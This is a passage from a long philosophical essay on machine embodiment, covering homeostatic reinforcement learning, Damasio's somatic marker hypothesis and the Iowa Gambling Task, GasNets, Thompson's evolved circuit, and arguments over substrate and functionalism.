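| Charge affects the reward, but the robot does not use it when choosing | none | yes |
| Charge sets only the temperature τ | more or less random, with the same favourite action | only through which actions it happens to try |
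| Charge affects the reward, and the robot uses it when choosing | yes, if it has learned at different levels of charge | yes |

The second design is easy to mistake for the fourth because its designer can truthfully say that the robot is rewarded for meeting its needs. But if the robot learned to visit the charger when its battery was low, it will keep visiting with a full battery until enough unrewarded visits teach it to stop, whereas a rat that has eaten its fill doesn't have to learn that it is no longer hungry.

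### Is it only a reward term?

A sceptic may say that all of this is ordinary reinforcement learning with biological names attached. Candia-Rivera subtracts a cost from the reward, and Keramati and Gutkin calculate a reward from a distance. Renaming "energy" as "points" would not change the mathematics. In the nutritional model, the agent's environment even includes the dynamics within the body, so the standard diagram of agent and environment would place the body outside the learner, with everything else in the environment.

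The sceptic is right that any of these agents can be described mathematically as maximising a reward that depends on a somewhat larger set of variables. But if Keramati and Gutkin's theory is correct, the same description fits an animal, and nobody concludes that the animal has no body. Calling something a reward identifies its role in learning but leaves open what it depends on. It also matters little that the diagram puts the body outside the learner. A brain could be drawn as a learner with the rest of the animal outside it, and we call the whole animal embodied. Likewise, the claim about the robot concerns the machine with its battery and motors, not the learning program alone.

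Another problem with the objection is that the internal variable can act in ways other than through reward. In Candia-Rivera's framework, the variable also sets the temperature, and the anticipatory signal adjusts the policy without being something the agent tries to maximise. In the network of Man and colleagues, the regulated state is the learning rate itself. To separate these effects from reward, an experimenter can switch off further learning, so that rewards can no longer change anything, and then alter the internal variable. If the system's choices still change, the variable is doing something at that moment besides supplying rewards, although training with rewards may have taught the system to respond that way.

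Some systems will fail this test. If a variable only adds to or subtracts from a score during training, the sceptic's description fits it better than "hunger" does. The reply also doesn't address the objection that an installed need is not the machine's own, since a designer chose the desired level of 100, the weights ρ and the balance λ.

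## Testing for somatic marking

A robot that goes to its charger when its battery is low is responding to its current condition, but people also respond to conditions they only expect. Someone who once got badly ill from eating oysters may feel slightly sick on seeing them on a menu, and turn the page before thinking about it. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that much of human choice works this way. His somatic marker hypothesis is the best-known account of how a body could help a mind to choose, and it suggests a more demanding test for machines than whether battery charge affects how a robot steers. But researchers still dispute whether the hypothesis is true of people, which limits what the test can show.

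### From outcome to gut feeling

Damasio started from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe one of them, known as EVR, who lost this region on both sides after a brain tumour. He did as well as other people or better on laboratory tests of memory, attention and reasoning, but in ordinary life he could not plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners. Later tests showed that he and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings, and Damasio suspected that this was why they made such bad decisions.

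His explanation has four steps:

1. An outcome changes the body. A large loss of money, for instance, makes the heart race and the palms sweat.
2. The brain links this change to the option that led to it. On Damasio's theory the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is crucial to making the link.
3. When the person considers the same option again, or a similar one, the bodily response returns. Sometimes the brain reactivates only its representation of the response, and the body itself does not change. Damasio calls this second route the as-if body loop.
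4. The response, or its representation, biases the choice before deliberation ends.

The reactivated response is the somatic marker. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes a passage from Damasio's 1994 book in which a negative marker works as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as a "beacon of incentive". Markers can be conscious, as gut feelings, or unconscious. They mainly reduce the number of options a person has to reason through carefully. Damasio rejects any account that explains human decisions by conditioning alone or by cognition alone.

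A simple robot like Walter's tortoise lacks anything like the second and third steps. Its current charge affects where it goes, but it never learns to associate places or actions with their effects on its battery.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Most of the evidence comes from a card game that Damasio's group designed at the University of Iowa. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins some money, and some also carry a loss. The table below shows the losses for decks A and C, taken from *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, which prints the original schedule card by card.

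| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

The player knows that some decks are worse than others, but not which ones or when the game will end. The Iowa group thought nobody could calculate the averages precisely during play, so a successful player would have to rely partly on feeling.

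In their first study, in 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. Two years later the group measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, in seven patients and either 12 or 15 healthy people (Dunn and colleagues give both numbers). Everyone responded after winning or losing. The healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they drew a card, and more strongly before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients did not. The third step of the hypothesis predicts this anticipatory response.

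In a third study, in 1997, researchers interrupted ten healthy players and six patients at intervals to ask what they understood about the game. The healthy players seemed to start favouring the good decks, and to sweat before choosing bad ones, while they still could not say which decks were which. About 30 per cent of the healthy players never clearly understood the game but still played normally, while half of the patients did understand it but still chose badly.

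The groups are small. Other laboratories have reproduced the patterns of choice more often than not, and the minority that also measured skin conductance have generally found the anticipatory response. The interpretation of these findings is much less certain.

### Did the players already know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group had underestimated what its players knew. The Iowa group had asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave things out when they answer such open questions, particularly things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland instead gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they could keep only one. Another 20 students answered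 the original questions, and the two groups of students played about equally well.

At every interruption from the twentieth card on, most of the students given the new questionnaire could identify one of the two decks that had paid best so far. Their answers were more reliable than their play. The sweating could therefore result from knowing that a deck was bad, and that knowledge could guide the choice without help from the body. Maia and McClelland claim only that this is possible, since the students' ability to report what they knew does not prove that they used it when they chose.

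Deck B pays out at least eight times before its first loss, so after eight cards from each deck, deck B has produced $800 and deck D only $400. A player who prefers deck B at that point is making the best use of the information available so far.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis concerns emotional signals, whether conscious or not, and does not require players to be ignorant. They also argued that the sweating began too early for conscious knowledge to explain it. Maia and McClelland (2005) re-examined their own data and found that by the fiftieth card at least 80 per cent of their students knew, on every measure, that the $50 decks were the good ones. They add that the Iowa results contain no statistically significant difference in sweating between the decks before about that point. The first part of the Iowa group's reply seems fair, since Damasio had always allowed for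 conscious markers. But Dunn and colleagues see it as a retreat from earlier claims about unconscious guidance, and say it makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making.

It is also unclear what the sweating signals. In the original game, the bad decks have larger wins and losses. When another team reversed this, so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing the good decks. Damasio's group answered that markers can be positive as well as negative. The theory does allow this, but then skin conductance cannot distinguish good decks from bad ones, and some other bodily signal would have to. In a study of 96 students who played a modified version of the game, only the best-performing third sweated more before drawing from bad decks. The middle third learned the game without doing so. In monkeys playing a simplified version, the skin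 response seemed to come after the decision, while the animal waited for its reward, which is too late to influence the choice.

The patients' choices are harder to explain without somatic markers, because some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients have trouble with reversal, meaning they cannot easily drop a response that used to be rewarded. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If their difficulty was a lack of markers, they should have had trouble with the reordered decks too.

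Bechara and colleagues answer that giving up a response requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They may be right, but the signal could also stay inside the brain. Maia and McClelland point out that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions, and that damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal. A signal that travelled through the heart and sweat glands would be slower and noisier.

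Reviewers still disagree about the hypothesis. Dunn and colleagues judged that Damasio had identified roughly the right brain regions, but that the psychological mechanism needed clearer specification and better evidence. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports the defenders' view that none of the criticisms is fatal and that other kinds of data support the hypothesis. But *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotion "rather overwhelming". The claim that emotion helps people choose looks much safer than the claim that it does so through the body.

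Somatic marking is therefore a poor requirement for embodiment in machines. If healthy people can choose well without it, its absence from a robot is weak evidence that the robot lacks a body. The regulatory role in the functionalist argument does not require it either, since hunger can change what an animal chooses without any learned link between an option and a bodily response. A machine with somatic markers would still be interesting, because its internal condition would shape its choices in a particularly rich way.

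### People with less bodily feedback

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to see whether people whose brains receive fewer signals from their bodies make worse decisions. Dunn and colleagues review three such studies that used the Iowa Gambling Task.

| Group | Feedback affected | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people with peripheral neuropathy | sensory signals from damaged nerves | mildly impaired | published only as a conference abstract, without peer review |
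| Six people with pure autonomic failure | automatic responses such as changes in heart rate | better than healthy controls | feedback from muscles remained |
| People with a spinal cord injury at the neck | sensation through the spinal cord from below the injury | no impairment | hormones, facial muscles and nerves outside the cord could still carry signals |

The most awkward result for Damasio comes from pure autonomic failure, a disease in which the nerves that control automatic bodily responses degenerate. The six patients tested did significantly better than the controls, so the small sample cannot be the reason the researchers found no impairment. The as-if loop may not save the hypothesis here either. Brain scans of 15 people with the disease showed less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, two regions that help to represent the state of the body, so the disease probably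 affects the as-if loop too.

Defenders can point to whatever feedback remains, or say that people with old spinal injuries have learned to rely on the as-if loop. If so, testing people soon after injury might reveal a problem. Both replies are reasonable, but Dunn and colleagues conclude that it is virtually impossible to block every route at once, which makes the hypothesis difficult to disprove.

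Some evidence points the other way. Patients with implanted stimulators on the vagus nerve, which runs between the brain and many internal organs, improved during the game when the device was secretly on and got worse when it was off, but their overall scores did not differ. In another experiment, people listened to stories in which someone's freedom or equality was under threat, while the experimenters gave them false feedback about their bodily reactions. When they later had to choose between the two values, they favoured the one that had apparently produced the stronger reaction, although their general ranking of the values stayed the same. Because the feedback was false, the result at best supports the idea that a represented bodily response can bias a choice.

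### The as-if body loop

Damasio has good reasons to include the as-if loop. It can work faster than a real bodily response, and it explains why people with reduced bodily feedback may still make good decisions. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a familiar situation triggers the learned emotional disposition, but the process bypasses the body "more often than not".

A functionalist can extend this to machines. If a brain can bias a choice by representing a racing heart while the heart beats normally, the bias doesn't require a racing heart. A machine can also represent a bodily change, so it seems that a machine could have somatic markers without a body that changes.

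The argument infers "never necessary" too quickly from "not necessary on this occasion". A pianist can rehearse a piece in her head only because she has spent years at a real piano. Dunn and colleagues compare the as-if loop to the brain's running predictions of limb movement. Such predictions stay accurate because real movements correct them. An as-if loop might depend on a real body in the same way. The psychologist William Marston suggested something similar in 1928, writing that an emotion might have been "built up, originally, by compounding of sensations" and afterwards remembered along with the kind of thing that caused it.

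The patients described above don't show whether this calibration is necessary. Most people with spinal injuries or autonomic failure had years of ordinary bodily feedback before they lost it, so any as-if loops they have could have been calibrated during that time.

The functionalist can reply that calibration depends on history, but that the history can be another system's. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned, by overheating, that a certain ramp brings its motor to 65 degrees, when the safe limit is 60. An engineer copies its software into a new robot of the same model. The new robot will correctly predict that the ramp would overheat it, although it has never overheated. So a system's as-if loop need not have learned from that system's own body.

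This reply works for the second robot because the robot has a motor that the prediction can be right or wrong about. If the engineer copies the software onto an office server, the prediction of 65 degrees is no longer about any part of the machine that makes it. The server might still choose good routes for a simulated robot, but it would not be predicting a change in its own body, which is what the brain does in the as-if loop.

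Inherited calibration also goes out of date. As a motor wears, a second ramp that used to heat it to 55 degrees may start to heat it to 65, and the robot will keep treating that ramp as safe until real readings correct it. The as-if loop therefore gives a functionalist good reason to think that an embodied machine need not check its body's state before every choice, but very little reason to think that a machine could do without a body altogether.

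### Telling a marker from a learned value

A machine does not need markers to win the Iowa game. A very simple program could do it by keeping an average for each deck and updating it after every card:

new average = old average + (result of this card − old average) / number of cards drawn from that deck

Deck B's average is $100 after eight cards and −$25 after ten. Deck D's average falls from $50 to $25 between the same two points. If the program samples every deck and then draws mostly from the one with the highest average, it will choose deck B most often at first and later abandon it. Healthy people do roughly the same, but the program has no internal condition of any kind.

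Numbers like these are ordinary learned values. Dunn and colleagues note that standard learning algorithms can solve such problems, and that the Iowa group has itself used one to model results from the game without referring to somatic markers. If the algorithm were taken as a description of how markers work, as a defender might suggest, the averages in the program would count as somatic markers too, and the word "somatic" would no longer mean anything.

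To have a somatic marker, a machine would have to go through all four of Damasio's steps. The outcome of choosing an option must change a variable that the machine regulates, and the machine must link this change to the option. When the machine later considers the option, the change, or a representation of it, must return and influence the choice. A tester can interfere with each of these steps.

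Take the warehouse robot and the ramp that overheated it. The ramp is the shortest route, so the robot will use it unless something puts it off. There are at least three ways in which the earlier episode could do that:

- The robot has stored a low score for the ramp.
- Considering the ramp makes the robot predict a high motor temperature. The prediction enters the same part of the software that normally receives the real reading, and has the same effects there.
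- Considering the ramp sets off the robot's protective response. It starts the fan and cuts the current to the motor, its sensors register the change, and this turns it against the ramp.

The second design has something like an as-if loop, and the third has something like a full body loop. All three robots take the long way round, so a visitor to the warehouse could not tell them apart. The table gives the expected results of two interventions made while the robot is choosing a route.

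| Design | Tester blocks the fan and the cut in current | Tester holds the predicted temperature at a normal level |
|---|---|---|
| Stored score | still avoids the ramp | still avoids the ramp |
| As-if loop | still avoids the ramp | takes the ramp |
| Body loop | takes the ramp | still avoids the ramp |

The tester also needs to check when the fan starts. If it starts only after the robot has chosen a route, it is a consequence of the decision, as the monkeys' skin response seemed to be.

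The as-if design needs one further check, because plenty of ordinary planning software predicts temperatures and avoids routes that would be too hot. To count as a marker, the prediction must affect the system as a real change would. Damasio thinks markers hold attention and working memory on an option as well as marking it good or bad. If a hot motor normally makes the robot scan for shade and put off heavy loads, then evaluating the ramp should briefly trigger some of the same behavior. A prediction that only lowers one route's score is a forecast, not a marker.

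Existing designs have parts of this chain. An agent built on Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reward could store an outcome's value as a plain number without ever reactivating a bodily state. The image classifier by Man, Damasio and Neven has something like the first step, since what it recognises alters its learning rate, but it can adapt to changed labels without anticipatory bodily responses to particular options. Candia-Rivera's anticipatory signal is nearer to an as-if loop because it forecasts the agent's own condition, but it mainly adjusts the agent's general level of caution, whereas a somatic marker is tied to a particular option.

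Agents built on language models are easy to misjudge on this test. Suppose such an agent uses software tools and keeps notes on how earlier attempts went. After a tool fails badly, the agent records a warning, and the next time it reads the warning and picks a different tool. The warning is a learned value expressed in words. If the agent also writes that it has a bad feeling about the tool, the tester learns nothing new, because a model trained on human writing can produce that sentence without any change in a variable it regulates. In a sense, real bodies calibrated the sentence, since people with bodies wrote the text that the model learned from. But the as-if loop represents changes that a system expects in its own body.

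The agent would come closer if it had something of its own to regulate, such as a limited computing budget, and had to stop when the budget ran out. Suppose that a certain tool once used up nearly all of the budget and forced the agent into a frugal mode, with shorter plans and fewer searches. If just considering that tool later began to switch the agent into frugal mode, and this made it choose another tool, all four steps would be present in some form. A critic could still object that a computing budget is nothing like a body, but testing for markers can't settle whether the regulated quantity is of the right kind.

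### Damasio's later position

Damasio emphasises the body much more in his recent work than the as-if loop might suggest. Damasio and Damasio (2024) argue in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that consciousness begins with homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that these depend on two features of the nervous system.

One feature is that the nervous system lies entirely inside the body it senses. When part of the body is injured, the nervous system can produce pain and release chemicals that treat the damage and reduce the pain. It has no comparable relationship with anything outside the body. The other feature is that neural and bodily processes mix. Many interoceptive nerve fibres have little or no myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates other nerves, so molecules in the surrounding tissue can affect them directly. Some of the regions that receive their signals also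 lack the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood.

Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, compare the rapid all-or-nothing pulses of well-insulated nerves to digital signals. Poorly insulated nerves can also carry slow, continuous changes, as an analogue device does. About 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus nerve carry information towards the brain, and in mammals about 80 per cent of its fibres have no myelin, the insulating layer. The fibres lie so close together that their electrical fields might influence one another, although they say this has yet to be confirmed in the interoceptive system. Singer and Damasio think current AI reproduces perception, reasoning and language well, but reproduces this kind of continuous self-monitoring poorly.

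Both papers are about feeling and consciousness, so they do not directly contradict the idea that a machine could have somatic markers. Damasio has always said that markers can operate without consciousness. A robot could meet every condition in the previous section and, in his current view, feel nothing.

The condition about location does bear on embodiment, because it concerns how a controller is related to the thing it regulates. Many robots satisfy it in the plain sense that the controller sits in the same casing as the battery and motors and acts on the same heat and charge that it senses, though a robot whose software runs in a distant data centre does not. Mingling is harder to find. In most robots, a motor's heat reaches the controller only as a number from a thermometer. If the chip sat beside the motor and slowed down as it warmed, the heat would also affect the controller directly,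 somewhat as chemicals in the blood affect an interoceptive nerve. Engineers normally treat this effect as a fault and design robots to avoid it.

The argument about graded signals is weaker as an objection to machines. Singer and Damasio accept that digital systems can sometimes behave like analogue ones, though this often takes a lot of computation, and they describe memristive devices, newer components that retain a trace of earlier signals, as promising. They document how interoceptive nerves carry information, but they do not show that regulation or choice would suffer if the same information arrived in small digital steps. A thermometer that measures a motor's temperature to a hundredth of a degree, a thousand times a second, already gives a robot more detail than it could use in deciding whether to take a ramp.

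## How finely a body's functions must be copied

A robot can choose between two ramps using only a rough temperature reading. A mammal's brain receives information about body temperature along with hormones, dissolved gases and other chemicals, which reach different cells at different times and in different amounts. Whether a machine can do what a mammal's body does depends partly on how much of this detail it has to reproduce.

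### One role at several grains

The table describes hunger at three grains, or levels of physical detail, and suggests what could fill the role at each.

| Grain | What the state does | What could fill the role |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | arises when energy is low, and makes sources of energy more attractive | hormones in a rat, a battery gauge in a robot |
| Medium | combines a slow signal about stored energy with a fast one about recent intake, each with its own effect on behaviour | hormones, or two electronic signals with different delays |
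| Fine | particular molecules spread through the blood, reach each tissue at a certain time and concentration, and act on receptors there | perhaps only chemicals very like the original ones |

Much of the dispute over substrate arises because people have different rows of this table in mind. Once they agree on a level of detail, they can often say fairly easily whether silicon could copy a body's functions at that level. Deciding which level matters for having a body is much harder.

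Some disputes over substrate are about whether copying functions is enough, rather than how finely they must be copied. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar arranges theories of mind on a scale from liberal to conservative. Behaviourists care only about how a system is disposed to behave. Input-output functionalists, including Pelczar, care about how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, however it is wired inside. Mainstream functionalists also care about the wiring, down to the level of neurons. Each of these views requires a finer description of the system than the last. But at the conservative end is what he calls organicism, the view that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours. Its best-known defender, Ned Block, thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness that is not a function.

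Pelczar contrasts Block with the philosopher Rosa Cao, who thinks biology matters because it makes a functional contribution that nothing else can. Someone could answer Cao by finding another material that makes the same contribution, or by showing that minds don't need it, but no amount of functional detail would satisfy Block. Critics of embodied machines can take either position. A critic who says a body must be living tissue, whatever functions it performs, rejects the first step of the functionalist argument, so a more detailed machine would not change her mind.

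### Stapleton's two theses

Stapleton's full position combines internal embodiment with particular embodiment, the claim that the details of a system's implementation matter to cognition.

Stapleton admits that internal embodiment on its own would not show that a thinker needs an internal body. The organs may matter only because they perform certain functions, such as giving an animal a sense of what is good or bad for it, and something in the brain or outside the body might perform those functions equally well. She calls this kind of internal embodiment trivial because it makes no difference that the functions are internal.

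This concedes quite a lot to the functionalist. If the organs' contribution can move to another place, why can't it also move to another material? The thesis of particular embodiment is supposed to rule this out. If the details of the body matter, a broad functional description such as Clark's larger mechanism of brain, body and world leaves out too much. Stapleton supports the thesis with two cases from evolutionary robotics, in which a program generates candidate designs, tests them, breeds from the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

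### Networks with simulated gas

Some nerve cells release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue and affects cells that have no direct connection to the source. Philippides, Husbands and colleagues (2005), in *Flexible Couplings*, describe GasNets, artificial networks inspired by such signals. Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, compared GasNets with otherwise similar networks without gas, which they called NoGas networks.

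In both kinds of network, each node adds up its inputs and calculates an output:

output = tanh( K × (sum of inputs) + b )

The function tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1, b is a fixed number for each node, and K sets how steeply the output responds to the inputs. In a NoGas network, K never changes. In a GasNet, each node has a position on a plane, and some nodes emit one of two virtual gases. One gas raises K in nearby nodes and the other lowers it. At a distance d from the source, the concentration is

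C = C₀ × e^(−(d/r)²) × T

where C₀ is the maximum, r is the radius beyond which the gas has no effect, and T rises from 0 to 1 while the node is emitting and falls back afterwards. A node halfway to the edge therefore receives up to 78 per cent of the maximum. The gas lets one node change how another responds without any link between them, and the effect can outlast the signal that caused it.

The task was to steer a robot to a white triangle in a black-walled arena, under very variable lighting, while ignoring a white square. GasNets consistently evolved a solution in significantly fewer trial evaluations than NoGas networks. To find out why, Smith and colleagues examined two successful controllers, one of each kind, that used the same strategy. As the robot turned, each controller timed how long the upper part of its view stayed bright, which is longer for a square because a triangle narrows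 towards the top. The GasNet used the build-up and decay of gas as its timer. The NoGas network used an equivalent timer that had evolved from three interconnected nodes, which drifted slowly from one stable state to another.

Smith and colleagues then changed the speed of the robot's motors, which upset the timing, and let the controllers evolve again until they performed perfectly. They also repeated the test with 20 controllers of each kind, in case the matched pair had favoured the GasNet. The table gives the average number of generations needed.

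| Controllers | Motor speed | GasNet | NoGas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | doubled | 10 | 409 |
| Matched pair | cut to a quarter | 30 | 591 |
| 20 of each kind | doubled | 107 | 240 |
| 20 of each kind | cut to a quarter | 108 | 116 |

The difference between 108 and 116 is not statistically significant, although the medians for that test, 13 and 21, differ significantly. The advantage is real, but it is much smaller in the wider sample than in the matched pair.

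Stapleton concludes that explaining why a controller is adaptable takes a more detailed description than explaining why it succeeds. Both timers worked, so they would count as the same if described only by the task they performed, but one was far easier to adjust. Her conclusion seems right, and it is a good reason to include spreading, slowly decaying signals in an account of how bodies and brains adapt.

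The gas in a GasNet is a set of numbers in a computer, so the result gives no reason to think that only living matter can provide such signals. The advantage came from a pattern of influence over space and time, which a digital machine calculated without any nitric oxide. Controllers evolved in this simulation have also worked on a real robot. If anything, GasNets support a functionalist who is willing to describe the role in more detail. The NoGas network also succeeded, so even this detail was optional for the task. Husbands, Philippides and colleagues (2010) later compared variants of the design in *Spatial, Temporal, and Modulatory Factors Affecting GasNet Evolvability*. Such comparisons could show which features of gas signalling matter.

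### A circuit that depended on its chip

Stapleton's other case involves real hardware. Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be reconnected by software. He used artificial evolution to configure a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and he tested every candidate configuration on the chip itself.

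The circuit had no clock or external components to time the tones. Each cell passed on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasted more than 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit performed it perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit could do without, and found that it needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no connection to the output, even through other cells. One had an output connected to nothing, yet holding that cell constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Copying only the wiring diagram into another medium would therefore have left out something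 the circuit needed.

Stapleton thinks this blurs the line between an algorithm and its implementation. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) cites Thompson's work on such chips as a case in which dependence on physical layout severely limits multiple realisability. Thompson's results suggest a milder limit. When he moved the evolved population to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, though its performance began to decline outside that range.

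So the physical details mattered a great deal to this circuit, but much less to the role it filled, since Thompson notes that the task would be trivially easy for a circuit with a clock. The chip was also made of silicon, so a function can depend closely on the physics of its hardware without depending on anything alive.

GasNets imitate signalling in the brain and Thompson's circuit sorts tones, so neither case is about an internal body. Stapleton reasons that the body's interior is also a complex, evolved system, so its functions are probably just as hard to separate from the material that performs them. This is plausible, and it suggests that copying a rat's hunger exactly would be very difficult. But it gives much less reason to deny that a robot has a body if the robot regulates itself in its own way.

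### Functions that living tissue cannot easily separate

According to Seth, Cao argued in a 2022 paper that mental functions are closely intertwined with one another and with the underlying physiology and metabolism. Evolution builds on whatever is already there, so each part comes to depend on accidental features of the others. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this generative entrenchment. As these dependencies accumulate, fewer other materials could perform the same functions, and Cao thinks silicon is probably excluded.

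One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes. She argues that a silicon replacement for neurons would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of locations. GasNets show that a computer can reproduce this kind of influence, but the networks in the triangle experiment started with only ten nodes, and Cao's objection is that the problem becomes unmanageable at the scale of a brain.

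Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) provide another example, which Seth also cites. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, or spikes. According to their study, some spikes protect the neuron that produces them by preventing a build-up of reactive oxygen species, which are damaging by-products of metabolism. If so, the same spike can both signal to other cells and help maintain the neuron, and a full explanation of a neuron's signals has to include its metabolism.

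A silicon part in a living brain would produce no reactive oxygen species, so it would not need the spikes that protect neurons against them. But the missing spikes would still affect the surrounding neurons, so the part would have to calculate when the tissue it replaced would have needed to spike. A robot built from scratch has no surrounding neurons that depend on these spikes, so its designers can leave out protection against damage the robot never suffers. Entrenchment therefore counts more strongly against replacing parts of an animal than against building a different kind of body.

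The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation applies a similar point to computing. Computation on an ordinary computer is immortal in the sense that the program can outlast the machine, because the same software gives the same result on other hardware. But keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0 requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth argues that brains are too energy-efficient to be doing this. If brains compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, meaning they can't be separated from the particular hardware that performs them.

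The argument concerns how brains run on so little energy. It may well be right, but a machine that used more energy could still fill the same role. Thompson's circuit came close to mortal computation, since it lost accuracy even when he moved it elsewhere on the same chip. A function can therefore depend on particular hardware without requiring living hardware. A robot that regulates the heat of its own motor is also tied to that motor in one respect, whatever its software runs on.

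### Replacing the parts one at a time

David Chalmers has developed a well-known thought experiment meant to show that silicon could support consciousness. Surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with silicon devices, each of which responds to every possible input exactly as the original cell would. At the end, the brain is entirely silicon, but its organisation is the same and the person behaves as before. Replacing a single cell surely wouldn't end her consciousness, so it is hard to see why replacing a hundred, or all of them, would. It also seems odd that her experience could fade while she went on talking about it normally.

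Block replies that this assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on the material, her experience would change as the material did. Seth adds that she might not notice, since people don't always notice when their experience changes. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects to an earlier step, arguing that silicon parts would inevitably work differently because a neuron's activity also depends on metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing. If the replacements don't behave exactly like the originals, there is no reason to expect the person to stay the same.

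The same story applies to bodies, and part of it has already happened. A person with diabetes can wear a sensor and pump that track her blood sugar and deliver insulin, doing some of what her pancreas used to do. Nobody thinks she has become less embodied. This version also avoids the worry about unnoticed change, at least if embodiment means regulation, because doctors can measure whether her blood sugar is still in range.

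But the pump still delivers insulin. Electronics have replaced the controller but not the chemical it uses to affect the rest of her body, because her cells respond to insulin and not to a voltage. This is the entrenchment that Cao describes. Someone who thinks that bodies must be alive can also make an equivalent of Block's charge, arguing that the patient is embodied because of her remaining living tissue and that each further replacement would make her less embodied, however well the devices worked.

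The replacement argument can also be run in reverse. Suppose a self-regulating robot has no body, as the critic believes, and its parts are gradually replaced with living ones that do the same jobs. If no single replacement could give a body to something that lacked one, the animal at the end would have no body either, which is absurd. The functionalist can answer that the original version starts from an uncontroversial case, while the reverse starts from a disputed claim about a robot, and the absurd result is a reason to reject that claim. That answer works only if small replacements make no difference to whether something has a body, which the critic denies, so neither version gives her an independent reason to change her mind.

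### Which details count

A functionalist can require a body's functions to be copied at quite a fine grain and still allow for embodied machines, as Stapleton does. On her view, which she calls nanofunctionalism, different materials could in principle perform these functions if they reproduced them at a much finer grain than functionalists usually require. She leaves open whether this amounts to multiple realisability in the full sense.

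Demanding every detail would also exclude animals. People cool themselves mainly by sweating, dogs by panting, and lizards by moving into the shade. If the role of temperature regulation included sweat, dogs and lizards would not fill it. This is Shiller's complaint about chauvinism again. It is a strong objection to any description drawn from one species, but a weaker one against a critic who asks only for details that all animals share, such as cells with membranes and a metabolism that takes place in water. She can exclude robots without excluding lizards, but she then has to show that these details contribute to regulation, since animals might share them only because they have common ancestors.

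Seth describes how to investigate this experimentally. He calls a coarse variable causally closed if intervening on it determines the outcome as far as anything could, so that finer details add nothing. If moving charge between the cells of a robot's battery never changes what the robot does, as long as the total stays the same, then "total charge" is a detailed enough description. But suppose two rats have the same total energy, one mostly as fat and the other with more sugar in its blood, and they look for food differently. "Total energy" would then be too coarse to describe a rat's hunger. Engineers make sure that software has this closure, but Seth warns that evolved systems may have it only partly or not at all.

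Such tests could show which details affect a particular animal's behaviour, and would be much better than relying on intuition, but they wouldn't establish how much of that detail something needs in order to have a body. If a rat's hunger depends on twenty variables and a robot's on two, the rat has more complex regulation, but someone still has to decide whether two variables are enough for the robot to have a body.

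Defenders of machines often add that something difficult may still be possible. The abstract of *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* draws this distinction, accepting that AI consciousness is possible in principle if computational functionalism is true but questioning whether anyone could build a conscious system in practice. Seth fairly replies to people who imagine the difficulties away that we can't learn much about our world by imagining things its laws rule out. But this reply works only where there is good reason to think the laws do rule something out. If a silicon brain would need more nitric oxide detectors than anyone could build, that sounds more like an engineering problem than a law of nature, although Cao's wider claim about how functions depend on materials may be stronger.

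### How strong the objections are

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? A Framework for Classifying Objections and Constraints*, offer a way to grade these arguments. They classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems by level and by force. The level is where the objection applies: to a system's inputs and outputs, to its algorithm, or to its physical implementation. Force comes in three degrees:

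- Degree 1 objections deny that computation alone determines consciousness, but leave open whether a digital system could be conscious.
- Degree 2 objections hold that it would be very hard to give a digital system the right structure.
- Degree 3 objections hold that it would be impossible.

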